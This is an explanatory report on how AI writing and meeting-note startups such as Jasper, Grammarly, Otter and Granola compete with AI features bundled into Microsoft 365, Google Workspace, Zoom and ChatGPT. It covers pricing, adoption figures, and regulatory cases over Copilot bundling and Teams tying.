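Jasper said in October 2023 that its enterprise revenue had quadrupled, but its total revenue could still have fallen. For example, if enterprise revenue had risen from $5 million to $20 million while revenue from other customers fell from $70 million to $40 million, the total would have dropped from $75 million to $60 million.

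### Brand rules and approvals

Jasper did not cut its price in response to ChatGPT. Its cheapest plan still cost $39 a month in the autumn of 2023, compared with $20 for ChatGPT's paid plan, according to EMARKETER's *What should marketers know about Jasper?*. In terms of the note-taking example, Jasper gave up on users who were satisfied with the free version and kept its price for those whose needs the free version didn't meet. It decided that those users worked in the marketing departments of large companies.

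Unlike a freelancer, a company with forty people writing copy has to make it all sound like one company, keep out claims its lawyers have forbidden and get it approved. Jasper now stores a customer's style guide, tone and target audiences and applies them to everything it generates. It turns one brief into a matching set of blog posts, emails, advertisements and landing pages. The text can go straight into Adobe Workfront or Wrike, where marketing teams assign and approve work. Jasper also stopped relying only on OpenAI and now chooses among several companies' models for each task.

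Some of this is easy to copy. Contrary Research pointed out that in November 2023 OpenAI began letting users build custom versions of ChatGPT, which could imitate a brand's voice. The approvals and integrations are harder to replace, though the integrations connect to software that Adobe and Wrike own.

Jasper's 2026 products move further from its original writing assistant. In June, it launched an agent that tracks how a brand appears in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, then rewrites the customer's content to improve the results (Jasper, 2026). In October, it expanded a service that places its engineers in customers' marketing teams (Blake, 2026). This ties Jasper more closely to each customer, but supplying engineers costs much more than adding a software user.

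Copy.ai made a similar move with much less money, having raised about $14 million in all. It turned to sales teams, offering agents that research a prospect, write a sequence of emails and send it to the customer database. Asplund thought startups still run by their founders and valued under $1 billion would manage such a change best. Jasper, by contrast, was valued at $1.5 billion and soon had a new chief executive.

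### Jasper in late 2026

The most favorable figures come from Jasper itself, which reported in May 2025 that it had more than 900 enterprise customers, including nearly 20% of the Fortune 500 (Jasper, 2025). It did not say how much these customers spend, and a corporation could count as a customer even if only one team was trying the product.

Jasper also paid for a September 2025 Forrester study, *Total Economic Impact*, which found a return of 342% over three years. Forrester interviewed people at four organizations that used Jasper and combined them into one hypothetical company with $46 billion in revenue and 300 Jasper users. Interviews with former customers would also have been useful.

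The study's net gain of $2.6 million at a 342% return implies costs of about $760,000 over three years, or roughly $70 per user per month, including the customer's own expenses. Jasper's big customers may therefore pay no more per user than its freelancers did in 2022. The totals also imply benefits of about $3.4 million over the same period, so the "$2.2M in annual time savings" that Jasper advertises cannot have come in every year and looks like the three-year total.

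Outside evidence is thinner. Jasper came first in IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Content Creation Platforms May 2026* (2026), with 32.4% of votes to Grammarly's 25.6% and Copy.ai's 14.8%, but such votes mostly measure name recognition. Info-Tech's *Jasper AI* includes user reviews from 2026, so people still use the product and some like it. On 3 December, Jasper (2026) announced that Forrester had named it a Leader among content creation tools, with the highest score for strategy, but Forrester did not assess the company's finances.

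Jasper promoted or hired new heads of marketing and finance in August 2026, according to MarketScale's *Jasper names a CMO and CFO*, and in November it appointed Alex Rindels as its third chief executive. Four years after ChatGPT's release, Jasper is still operating, with large customers and a product that does much more than call a model. It is unclear whether the company is bigger than it was in 2022.

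### Grammarly and the text box

Grammarly, founded in 2009, checks and rewrites what people have already written. Its browser extension appears in Gmail, Google Docs and almost any other text box on the web. It also has phone keyboards and a Microsoft Office add-in, so users don't have to remember to open it. Jasper was only starting to build this kind of distribution when ChatGPT arrived. Grammarly had 40 million daily users by mid-2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Grammarly acquires Superhuman to build an AI-native productivity suite* (2025).

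Sacra's *Grammarly* estimates annualized revenue of $350 million in 2021, $500 million in 2022, $650 million at the end of 2024 and $700 million in May 2025. TBPN Digest puts annual revenue at roughly $800 million in July 2025, so Sacra's estimates may be low. Either way, Grammarly kept growing, but its annual growth slowed from 43% in 2022 to between 10% and 12% in 2024.

Grammarly's distribution depends on text boxes that other companies own, so Google can put a rewrite button in Gmail next to Grammarly's or in front of it. Grammarly therefore bought products where people write. In December 2024 it acquired Coda, which makes shared documents, and Coda's co-founder Shishir Mehrotra became chief executive of Grammarly. In mid-2025 it bought Superhuman, an email program with about $35 million in annual revenue, according to Entrepreneur India. Email was Grammarly's largest use, and it was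 already handling 50 million emails a week inside other companies' programs. Sacra's *Why Grammarly bought Superhuman* explains both deals as a way to sell more products to people who already have Grammarly installed. This is bundling, and it also matches Rampell's advice to own the product customers start with.

Grammarly's parent company took the name Superhuman in October 2025, while the writing assistant remained Grammarly, according to Komo's *AI Writing & Productivity*. "Grammarly" was a poor name for a suite of documents, email and agents because it describes a single feature, which Word and Docs now include. The choice of replacement was still unusual, since the company took it from an acquisition that brings in about a twentieth of its revenue. Everything PR News' *Grammarly's $13B Valuation* says that everyone still calls the company a grammar checker. The $13 billion valuation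 dates from 2021, before the acquisition and the name change.

### ChatGPT or the button in Word

Asplund attributes Jasper's lost subscriptions to customers who replaced a $50 plan with ChatGPT, a better general product that was free or $20. Asplund also mentions the writing help built into Word, Google Docs and phones, a separate cause that accounts of Jasper's trouble often conflate with competition from ChatGPT.

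Jasper's troubles began before AI writing tools were widely available in office software. By the end of September 2023, it had cut its forecast, laid off staff and changed its chief executive. Google had put its AI writing tools for Docs and Gmail on general sale only a month earlier. Microsoft did the same with Copilot in Word that November, and Apple's rewriting tools reached iPhones in October 2024. Customers may have put off renewing Jasper because they knew these tools were coming, but freelancers on monthly plans had no need to plan that far ahead.

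The built-in versions were also not obviously better. Microsoft's used OpenAI's models, as Jasper did, and started from the open document but lacked Jasper's templates. Its advantage was that it was already in the software people used. ChatGPT lacked that advantage in November 2022, when it was a new website with no default placement. It won because it could write an ad, revise it on request and also answer questions unrelated to marketing, such as one about tax, for free. Jobs objected that Dropbox didn't control an operating system, but a competitor didn't need one to beat Jasper. Jasper's customers had found it on the open web and could find ChatGPT there just as easily.

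Grammarly seems more likely than Jasper to have been hurt by built-in tools, and Sacra blames the assistants in Office and Google Workspace for its slowdown. But the timing doesn't fit that explanation well either. If revenue was $500 million in 2022 and grew 12% in 2024 to $650 million, it was about $580 million in 2023, so growth had already dropped to about 16% that year. Most of the slowdown came before the assistants were widely available. ChatGPT may have caused it, or Grammarly may have been running out of people who wanted a grammar checker, but yearly estimates aren't enough to tell which.

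ChatGPT did much more damage to Jasper and Copy.ai than the writing tools built into other products did. Those tools mainly affected what the companies could do next. Jasper's Chrome extension might have become a cheap writing aid for everyone, as Grammarly's had, but by 2024 it would have had to compete with Google's own tools in Google Docs.

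## Office suites: Copilot and Gemini added to existing subscriptions

Microsoft and Google already had customers for the AI writing tools they added to Word and Google Docs. Microsoft sells Microsoft 365, the subscription that contains Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and Google sells Workspace, which contains Gmail, Docs and Meet. Microsoft alone had 470 million paid business seats, each a licence for one person, in October 2026 (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). It can offer a new AI assistant to all of those people through contracts their employers have already signed.

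A company with that distribution can charge separately for AI or include it in the subscription and raise the price for everyone. Microsoft charged businesses separately and raised the subscription price for households. Google charged separately at first but stopped within a year and a half.

### Thirty dollars from some or two dollars from all

Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to large companies in November 2023 for $30 per user per month, on top of the price of the suite. The assistant drafts documents in Word, analyses spreadsheets in Excel, summarizes meetings in Teams and answers questions using the company's files and email. Google launched its equivalent for Workspace at the same price in August 2023 and added a $20 version in February 2024.

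On 15 January 2025 Google withdrew both add-ons and included its Gemini assistant in its business plans. The Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user per month. Customers who had been buying the $20 add-on now paid $14 instead of $32, while customers who had not wanted Gemini paid $2 more. Administrators could switch the features off, but the price stayed the same.

Google lost $18 a month from each user who had the add-on and gained $2 a month from each user who didn't. The change raised Google's monthly revenue if fewer than one in ten users had bought the add-on, though Google also had to pay to run the model for more people.

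Microsoft made the same change to its household plans a day later, after introducing it in Australia the previous October. In the United States, the annual Personal plan rose from $69.99 to $99.99, which works out to $2.50 a month for Copilot. Microsoft said the change would reach most of its 84 million consumer subscribers, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*. The plans included a monthly allowance of AI use, and on Family plans only the subscription's owner could use it.

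| Date | Package | Price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an add-on for businesses | $30 per user per month |
| January 2025 | Google Workspace Business Standard, now with Gemini | $14 per user per month, up from $12 |
| January 2025 | Microsoft 365 Personal in the US, now with Copilot | $99.99 a year, up from $69.99 |
| December 2025 | Copilot Business, an add-on for companies with up to 300 users | $21 per user per month |
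| May 2026 | Microsoft 365 E7, a business suite with Copilot included | $99 per user per month |
| December 2026 | Usage charges for Copilot Business, on by default | Up to 4,000 credits per user per month unless the customer changes the limit |

With E7, Microsoft began bundling Copilot for businesses too. E7 combines E5, previously Microsoft's most expensive suite, with Copilot, the Entra security products and Agent 365, which companies use to manage their AI agents. At list prices the four cost $117 separately: $60 for E5, $30 for Copilot, $12 for Entra and $15 for Agent 365. E7 costs $99, so a company that would otherwise pay $87 for the other three gets Copilot for another $12. To win that customer, a rival assistant has to beat $12 rather than $30, which is the barrier Nalebuff described.

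Usage charges do the opposite. In July 2026 Microsoft began billing by use for Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft also turned on usage billing by default for small businesses from 1 December. At one cent a credit, which Microsoft has charged for pay-as-you-go use, the default limit comes to $40 per user per month, nearly twice the subscription price. Customers can set the limit to zero, but those who don't will see a separate price for the most expensive kind of work, which a rival can try to undercut.

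Microsoft is also cutting its costs by replacing rented models with models it trains. Microsoft (2026) told investors that its image model had reduced computing costs in PowerPoint by up to 84%, and that one of its small coding models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel. As ordinary requests become cheaper to process, Microsoft can include more of them in a subscription without charging for use.

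### Having Copilot, using it and paying for it

A company with 1,000 Microsoft 365 seats might buy 100 Copilot licences. All 1,000 employees would have an AI assistant, because the business suites include Copilot Chat, a more limited version, at no extra charge. Suppose that in a given month 60 of the licence holders use the full Copilot and 300 of the other 900 employees use Copilot Chat. Adoption is then 100% measured by access, 36% by use and 10% by paid licences.

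Microsoft's own numbers vary just as much. In October 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that about 900 million people a month used AI features in its products and that 150 million used one of its Copilots, CIO Dive reported. The Copilots include products besides the office assistant, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers. Three months later Microsoft disclosed for the first time that companies were paying for 15 million Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, among 450 million business subscribers. That count excludes consumer subscriptions and Copilot Chat users, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*.

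The latest count, from 29 July 2026, is "over 30 million". That is 6.4% of the 470 million business seats in October, up from 3.3% in January. Millward notes that Microsoft gave no new user numbers in October, so the share may be higher by now.

Microsoft also said that it added more than twice as many Copilot seats in the June quarter as in the March quarter. Since the total rose from 15 million to 30 million over those two quarters, it must have added roughly 5 million in the first and 10 million in the second. E7, a bundle that includes Copilot, went on sale in the June quarter, and "millions" of its seats sold within two months. Part of the jump therefore probably came from companies buying the bundle.

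The one-in-sixteen figure understates Copilot's success among office workers because the 470 million include frontline workers, such as shop assistants and warehouse staff. Their employers buy them cheaper plans and have less reason to add Copilot. Microsoft says frontline and small-business plans account for most of the recent growth in seats.

But the 30 million figure overstates how many people have chosen Copilot. In July, Nadella named fourteen customers with about 2 million seats in total, including NHS England with 505,000 and EY with 400,000. In deployments of that size, the employer chooses the assistant. EY, KPMG, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro, all on his list, also earn money by helping other companies install Microsoft's software, which gives them a reason to buy Copilot that ordinary companies don't have.

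Evidence on use is weaker, because Microsoft gives growth rates without the numbers behind them. In July it said conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams", but did not say how it measured engagement. It also said big customers now had more than 80% of their users active each month within days of installing Copilot, which used to take months, though a person who asks one question a month counts as active. In October it said daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Use is clearly growing fast, but it is unknown whether a typical licence holder opens Copilot every day or once a fortnight.

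Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot in the last three months of 2024 by giving licences to 1,000 staff. About two-thirds used it at least once a week and 30% at least once a day. Staff reported saving time, but the department did not find evidence that this had made them more productive.

Copilot was a much worse product then. Microsoft says that its user satisfaction scores doubled in the three quarters to July 2026 and rose by nearly another 20% by October. If it measured them the same way throughout, Copilot's score in autumn 2025 was about 40% of its October 2026 score. Copilot nonetheless had 15 million paid seats soon afterwards. That seat count is the clearest sign of how much distribution helped Copilot, because a startup with a product that so many users disliked would have struggled to get a second meeting with most of those customers.

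At list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. The real figure is lower because large customers negotiate discounts and small ones pay $21. Spread over all 470 million business seats, the list-price total is $1.91 per seat per month, close to the $2 that Google added to Business Standard. Charging separately for AI and including it in a higher subscription price can raise similar amounts, but, as in the note-taking example, competitors do better when the charge is separate. A company that replaces a $30 Copilot licence with a $25 competitor saves $5, while a Workspace customer who stops using Gemini saves nothing.

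The general price rise also quickly raised revenue from subscribers who took no action. Microsoft's consumer subscription revenue grew 24% in the June 2026 quarter and 17% in the next one, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Amy Hood, its finance chief, attributed the slowdown to the price increase dropping out of the year-over-year comparison, and she expects growth in the low teens next. Some of those subscribers were glad to have Copilot, but others did not know they could refuse it, which prompted regulators to intervene.

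### The plan Microsoft did not mention

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025 over how it told households about the price rise. Microsoft had written to about 2.7 million subscribers with auto-renewing plans. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the two emails and a blog post presented a choice between accepting Copilot at the higher price and cancelling. The annual price was rising from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

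Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. Microsoft revealed it only to people who had selected "Cancel subscription" and gone on to the next page. The ACCC learned of the plan from consumers' complaints and forums such as Reddit, and alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid it to keep more people on the more expensive one.

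Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, divide the allegation into three false statements: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more and that they had only two options. The extra charge on 2.7 million annual plans totals A$108 million to A$135 million a year, depending on how many are Family plans. For each breach, the court can impose a penalty of up to A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the benefit can't be determined, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover for the period replaces the three-times figure.

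Microsoft responded within days with a statement, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, that said "In hindsight, we could have been clearer." It emailed subscribers to express regret and offered refunds to those who switched to Classic. The ACCC also wants penalties, redress for consumers and an injunction. The case still appears to be before the Federal Court.

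Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 29 July 2026. The Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 in its Classic version (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out, and it stopped offering Classic to new customers. The CMA expects to gather evidence through December 2026 and has not found that Microsoft broke the law.

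Neither regulator objects to Microsoft adding Copilot to the subscription or raising the price. The ACCC would have had little to complain about if the first email had mentioned the Classic plan. Consumer law therefore limits how a company presents a bundle, so it does little to help a startup that competes with part of the bundle.

The missing option also makes the price rise poor evidence of demand for Copilot. If Microsoft had shown both plans side by side, the share choosing Copilot would have indicated how many households thought it was worth A$50 a year. Instead, those who paid the higher price include both people who wanted Copilot and people who never saw the alternative. The number who accept the refund would help to separate the two groups, but Microsoft had not disclosed that number when it made the offer.

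### Slack's complaint about Teams

Competition law can restrict bundling, and the main example in office software predates generative AI. In July 2020, Slack, a startup whose workplace chat program was popular with technology companies, complained to the European Commission about Microsoft Teams. Microsoft had launched Teams in 2017 and included it in its business suites at no extra charge. Slack argued that this was illegal tying, which means using a dominant position in one product to make customers take another.

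Microsoft controlled access to most of the customers Slack wanted, because their employers already paid for Office. Teams handled chat and video meetings well enough and required no new purchase, so it did not have to be better than Slack. Slack's revenue still grew 43% to $902.6 million in the year to January 2021. Besides making its complaint, Slack responded by selling itself to Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, for about $27.7 billion in a deal that closed in July 2021. The sale gave Slack a large sales force and a bundle of its own.

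The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. That autumn Microsoft began selling its suites without Teams in Europe for slightly less, and in April 2024 it extended the separation worldwide. The Commission considered these changes insufficient and in June 2024 sent Microsoft a statement of objections, the formal document setting out its preliminary case. It alleged that Microsoft had been tying Teams to its office programs since at least April 2019.

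In September 2025 the Commission closed the case by accepting commitments from Microsoft. It neither found that Microsoft had broken the law nor fined it, but it can fine the company for breaking the commitments. Microsoft must offer its suites without Teams for €1 to €8 a month less, depending on the suite. It must also let rivals' programs work with its own, including by embedding Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and let customers export their Teams messages. The commitments on prices last until 2032, and those on compatibility and data until 2035.

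A discount for customers who decline a bundled product can help a rival a great deal. In the earlier note-taking example, the suite's free version reduced the startup's revenue from $2.50 to $0.50 per potential user. If the suite's owner had to take $1 off the subscription of anyone who declined its note-taker, the startup's best price would rise from $1 to $1.50, three-quarters of users would buy and its revenue would be about $1.13, still less than half of what it earned before the suite added the feature. The example also assumes that each user makes the decision and keeps the dollar. In a company, the IT department decides, and if it has already installed Teams for everyone, it may not think saving €2 a head is worth the trouble of switching.

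The remedy also took more than five years. By then Teams had hundreds of millions of users, and Slack had belonged to Salesforce for four years. An AI startup that filed a complaint today and waited as long would get a remedy in early 2032. The commitments cover only Teams, so they do not require Microsoft to sell any suite without Copilot.

### Is it integration or the price?

Microsoft and Google both say that customers are better off when AI is part of the suite. To answer a question such as "what did we promise this client?", an assistant needs old emails, contracts and meeting notes, and a record of which ones the person asking may see. The suite already holds both. Microsoft has built a layer called Work IQ to supply this information to its AI. Customers also don't have to approve another supplier or send their files to another company. Nadella describes the subscription as something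 IT departments buy for everyone, so that all employees get each improvement in the models. Google's former add-on customers also now pay less than half as much as they did before.

Rivals argue that the suite's owner also controls the access that makes integration valuable. It can give its own assistant better access to the documents than competing assistants get, put its own button first, and include the cost in a subscription that customers can't easily leave. Competition lawyers call this *foreclosure*, meaning that rivals lose the chance to compete for customers, even those who might have preferred their product. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, made a related point about households when she said the Office bundle has "limited substitutes".

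The case for integration is partly separate from the case for a single price. An assistant that can read the customer's documents is useful because of its connection to the suite, and the Teams commitments are an attempt to give rivals a similar connection by order. If that works, customers could have a well-integrated assistant from another company, and integration would no longer be a reason to sell the suite and the assistant at one price. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models inside Copilot, so other companies' technology can work under the suite's permissions, though on terms Microsoft sets.

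The strongest reply is that each additional company with access to a customer's email gives attackers another target. That is a good reason to check rivals carefully before connecting them, but it doesn't justify charging customers the same price whether or not they take the suite's own assistant.

The price argument is harder for the rivals to win. Anyone who wanted Gemini in January 2025 gained from getting it for $2 instead of $20. The harm, if there is any, falls on people who paid $2 for something they didn't want and on later customers, who may have fewer assistants to choose from. Regulators can count the first group, but the harm to later customers is harder to measure because it depends on products that startups might never build.

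On 14 May 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software (*Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026). That status would let the CMA set rules for how Microsoft treats customers and rivals, without first spending years proving that a particular bundle was illegal. The CMA has asked customers and competitors whether bundling, poor compatibility or default settings limit their choices. It has a legal deadline of nine months, so a decision is due by mid-February 2027 unless it extends that deadline.

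## Meeting notes: Otter and Granola against built-in summaries

The three major video-call services, Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and Zoom, can now summarize meetings for participants. Startups sold that capability first, and several have kept growing.

An AI notetaker works in stages. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and speaker labelling, which engineers call diarization, matches each line to the person who said it. A language model then condenses the transcript into a summary, with the decisions and a list of who promised to do what. (Startups sell doctors a version that drafts the patient's notes.)

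Meeting notes look much more like a feature than a standalone product. Zoom already carries the audio, knows the participants' names and receives each microphone separately, so it can label the speakers with little extra work. An outside company has to send a *bot*, a program that joins the call as an extra participant, or record the sound on the user's computer, where the other callers' voices arrive mixed together. Notion, which makes a workspace for documents and projects, can name speakers automatically for users who connect its notetaker to Zoom or Meet, according to AlternativeTo's *Notion launches built-in AI notetaker, bringing meeting notes directly into the workspace* (2026). ChatGPT uses labels such as "Speaker 1" when it can't tell who is talking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*.

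### From a paid extra to no extra charge

| Date | Built-in version | Price on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Recaps in Microsoft Teams Premium | $10 per user per month on top of Teams |
| September 2023 | Zoom AI Companion | No extra charge on paid Zoom plans |
| August 2024 | "Take notes for me" in Google Meet | Paid add-on, from $10 per user per month |
| January 2025 | The same notes in Google Workspace Business Standard | Part of the $14 plan |
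| May 2025 | AI meeting notes in Notion | Part of the $20 Business plan |
| June 2025 | Record mode in ChatGPT | Part of the $25 Team plan |
| September 2026 | Meetings plugin in ChatGPT | Part of the Pro and Business plans |
| December 2026 | Notion Notetaker | No separate charge |

Zoom's pricing mattered most. From September 2023, Zoom gave its paying customers call summaries at no extra cost, and Google did the same sixteen months later.

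OpenAI quickly expanded access to meeting recording in ChatGPT. ITPro's *Latest ChatGPT update lets users record meetings* describes a tool for Team subscribers with Macs. A month later, the tool reached the $20 plan, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Gets Record Mode on Mac for Meeting Transcription* (2025). Recordings were limited to two hours, which OpenAI has since raised to four. The newer Meetings plugin saves notes that ChatGPT can use to update a project plan or draft a follow-up, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Pandey (2026), in *ChatGPT for Mac takes on Granola with meeting notes*, presents the plugin as a direct rival to Granola, the London startup that had made this kind of app fashionable.

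The built-in versions have gaps. The plugin is a beta for Macs. Record mode works best in English and can automatically join calendar calls only if they are on Google Meet. But the built-in versions are good enough for someone who wants to know what was decided in a meeting.

### Revenue, users and funding

Otter is the oldest of the well-known notetakers. Sam Liang and Yun Fu founded it in 2016, and its bot spread through video calls during the pandemic. When the company raised $50 million in 2021, VentureBeat reported that its revenue had risen 800% in 2020.

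Otter announced in March 2025, in *Otter.ai Breaks $100M ARR Barrier and Transforms Business Meetings*, that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue from subscriptions. Sacra's *Otter at $100M ARR* estimates that about 3% of Otter's 25 million users were paying. That is roughly $130 a year per paying user, so the typical customer was probably an individual or a small team.

Sacra also estimates that the $100 million was 56% more than a year earlier, which implies about $64 million in March 2024. Zoom had already been giving summaries away for six months when that year of growth began. Sacra puts Otter at $81 million at the end of 2024, so it would have added $17 million in nine months and then $19 million in three. The acceleration may only reflect the change from an outside estimate to the company's own number.

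Otter has not published a revenue total since its press release at $100 million. In October 2026 it raised $320 million from a General Catalyst fund, which it must repay with interest as its sales and marketing bring in revenue. Sriram (2026) reports in *Otter.ai raises $320 million in non-equity financing to expand enterprise business* that Liang, the chief executive, would not disclose enterprise revenue or the share of users who pay. A company that announced $100 million would probably have announced $200 million too, so Otter's revenue has probably not doubled in nineteen months, but this is far from showing that it has fallen. The financing is some evidence against a fall, because a lender who relies on new subscriptions for repayment must expect customers to stay for a while. But borrowing also let Otter avoid having new shareholders value the company.

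Otter's user count rose from an estimated 14 million in 2023 to more than 40 million in October 2026. But the 40 million includes everyone who has ever used Otter, and the company gives no monthly figure, according to 杨 (2026) in *会议记录工具Otter.ai获3.2亿美元新融资*, a Chinese news report. Because a cumulative count can't fall even if every customer leaves, it doesn't show how many people still use Otter.

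Granola, founded in 2023, has the steepest funding record:

- May 2023: $4.25 million in seed funding
- October 2024: $20 million, with 5,000 people using the app each week
- May 2025: $43 million, at a valuation of $250 million
- March 2026: $125 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion

These figures come from The Next Web's *London's Granola raises $125M to turn meeting recordings into enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026), which adds that Granola had not disclosed its revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Granola raises $125M at $1.5B valuation for its AI note-taking app* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that revenue grew 250% in the preceding quarter. Komo's *What is Granola?* instead puts revenue at 2.5 times the previous year's. Growth of 250% would multiply revenue by 3.5 in three months, far faster than 2.5 times in a year. Neither source gives a starting figure, so the claims can't be converted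 into dollars. Granola was growing quickly in March 2026, from a small base.

Fireflies, another bot-based notetaker, had more than 16 million users and a $1 billion valuation by March 2026, according to The Next Web. Sacra estimates its annual revenue at $11 million in one profile and about $15 million in another. Both estimates are probably out of date, since they would put the valuation at more than 65 times revenue.

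Plaud, whose product is mostly used outside video calls, has the largest revenue estimate. It sells a small recorder for $159 to $189 and subscriptions for the transcripts and summaries. Sacra's *$250M/year Granola for plumbers* estimates its annualized revenue at $250 million in September 2025, half of it from subscriptions. Pocket, a newer rival device, went from zero to an estimated $27 million in annualized revenue in five months, according to Sacra's *Pocket at $27M annualized revenue*. Video call platforms already have the audio of their meetings, but not of a plumber talking to a customer in a kitchen. Sacra finds some of the fastest growth in this in-person market.

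None of these figures fell after the built-in versions arrived. Demand for Otter survived the first eighteen months of Zoom's free summaries, and Granola built its whole business after they appeared. But Otter's last revenue figure predates both ChatGPT's record mode and Notion's notes, so there is less evidence about the effect of this stronger competition.

### Why people might still pay

Granola advertises in *The AI notepad for back-to-back meetings* that its app works with Zoom, Meet, Teams and every other meeting service. Salespeople join whatever call the customer sends, and a built-in summary belongs to the call's host, so a guest may never see it. Working with every service is a real advantage over Zoom, Microsoft and Google, and Dropbox survived Apple for much the same reason. The advantage is weaker against Notion and OpenAI, which have no call service to protect. Notion's notetaker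 works with every major service, and ChatGPT can record any call that plays through a Mac.

Recording without a bot made Granola popular. Many people find it awkward when an uninvited participant called "Notetaker" appears in a job interview or a negotiation. But ChatGPT doesn't send a bot either, and other developers can now buy bot-free recording software from Recall.ai to put meeting capture into their own products. Asplund's *Recall.ai at $31M/year growing 211% YoY* reports that Recall.ai added bot-free recording after Granola's success threatened Recall.ai's original business. It estimates that the company's annualized revenue reached $31 million in January 2026, up from $10 million the previous April. This growth suggests that features of other software are meeting a good deal of the demand for meeting capture.

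Dropping the bot also removes a way to reach new users. Sacra estimates that each Zoom call with an Otter bot led to about 7.5 new social interactions, and that is how Otter found most of its users without a large sales team. Granola relies only on its users to recommend it, since the other people on the call may not know it is there.

The claim to better notes is the hardest to check. Granola's users type rough notes during the meeting, and the app fills them out from the transcript, so the summary reflects what the user thought was important. The design is sensible, but rivals can copy it and rent the same models. The Next Web wrote in March 2026 that AI meeting notes were becoming a commodity. Praise for Granola's notes comes largely from Granola and its investors. A fair, inexpensive test would give users several summaries of the same meeting without naming the apps, and ask which they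 would pay for.

Startups have a better chance with specialized notes. Otter says that sales teams are among its main early adopters (Dina, 2026, *Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth*). Salespeople need more than a summary, because after a call they have to update the customer database and write to the customer. A tool that does both is closer to the litigators' summary tool than to a button in Zoom.

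The most ambitious claim is that a company's meeting transcripts become its memory. Kleiner Perkins' *Granola* (2026) calls the product a "system of record for conversational context". A *system of record* is the software that holds an organization's authoritative data, such as a hospital's patient records, and companies rarely replace one. Granola now lets other AI tools search its notes, so an agent preparing a proposal can look up what the client asked for in March. Otter makes a similar pitch, and Liang says enterprise customers are more likely to stay because whole teams use the product together.

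Individual users can easily move their notes out of Granola. *The AI dictation app everyone is talking about* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Wispr Flow, a dictation app, added a notetaker in August 2026 that imports a user's Granola notes with one click. Switching would be harder for a company that has connected its notes to a dozen other systems, but Granola only began selling those connections seriously in 2026. Like the startups' products, ChatGPT can answer questions using a user's past recordings, and OpenAI also offers a plugin that searches Zoom's meeting records from inside ChatGPT.

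### Consent and access to the audio

US federal law lets a person record a conversation if one participant agrees, including the person recording. California and roughly ten other states require everyone's agreement. A call service can easily meet that requirement by showing all participants a notice. A bot is at least visible in the list of participants. An app that records on one person's computer cannot notify the other participants, so the design that users like best leaves them with the most legal responsibility. OpenAI tells its users to get the right consents themselves. Notion lets a company's administrators decide how to notify people.

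In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian, filed a proposed class action against Otter in federal court. He alleges that Otter recorded him on a call although he had no account, and that it used such recordings to train its models. The second allegation could matter more, because some judges in California treat a supplier that can use a recording for its own purposes as an eavesdropper, and one that only stores it for the customer as more like a tape recorder. Speaker labels also carry legal risk. A proposed class action filed in Illinois in December 2025 alleges that Fireflies collected voiceprints without the written consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires.

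Employers also worry about security. Otter has users at about 86% of Fortune 500 companies, mostly because individuals signed up by themselves, and UC Today describes corporate security teams finding sensitive meetings in those personal accounts. Liang says many companies get in touch after discovering hundreds or even thousands of employees using Otter. Some will buy a company licence, while others will block Otter and switch on the notes in Teams, which their IT department has already approved.

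The platforms also control access to the audio. In March 2026 Zoom began requiring bots that join another organization's meeting to have authorization from a user on the call, which makes it harder for an Otter customer to send a bot to a meeting she is missing. Bot-free apps avoid that rule but depend on the operating system. On a Mac, even ChatGPT needs the user's permission to capture the computer's sound, and Apple decides what that permission allows. Microsoft is in an even stronger position because it owns both Windows and Teams.

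### What would count as absorption

Platforms and model makers have added meeting notes, so in that narrow sense absorption is complete. Smaller companies are doing the same. Granola added free voice typing in October 2026 (Agarwal, 2026, *Granola’s new voice typing feature lets you ditch the keyboard*), two months after Wispr Flow expanded from dictation into notes. ElevenLabs, the synthetic-speech company, has previewed an app that combines dictation and meeting notes (Owen, 2026, *What ElevenLabs' ElevenAI app means for your meetings*). Meeting notes are becoming a standard feature of voice products.

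The absorption thesis also predicts that people who get a summary with their call service or workspace will stop paying for a separate one. User counts and valuations can't settle whether this is happening. As in the earlier note-taking example, a startup could keep all its users while the price they will pay collapses. Renewal rates and revenue per paying user among customers who already have a built-in notetaker would be more useful, but neither Otter nor Granola publishes them.

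Otter's plan for 2027 should partly test whether built-in notes can replace it. Otter wants to at least double its enterprise revenue, and nearly every large company it approaches will already have notes in Zoom, Teams or Meet. But it also intends to double or triple its sales and marketing budget with the borrowed money, so higher revenue alone would not prove much. If those companies renew in 2028 at the same price, built-in notes have not replaced Otter, but they probably have if revenue drops as soon as the extra marketing stops.

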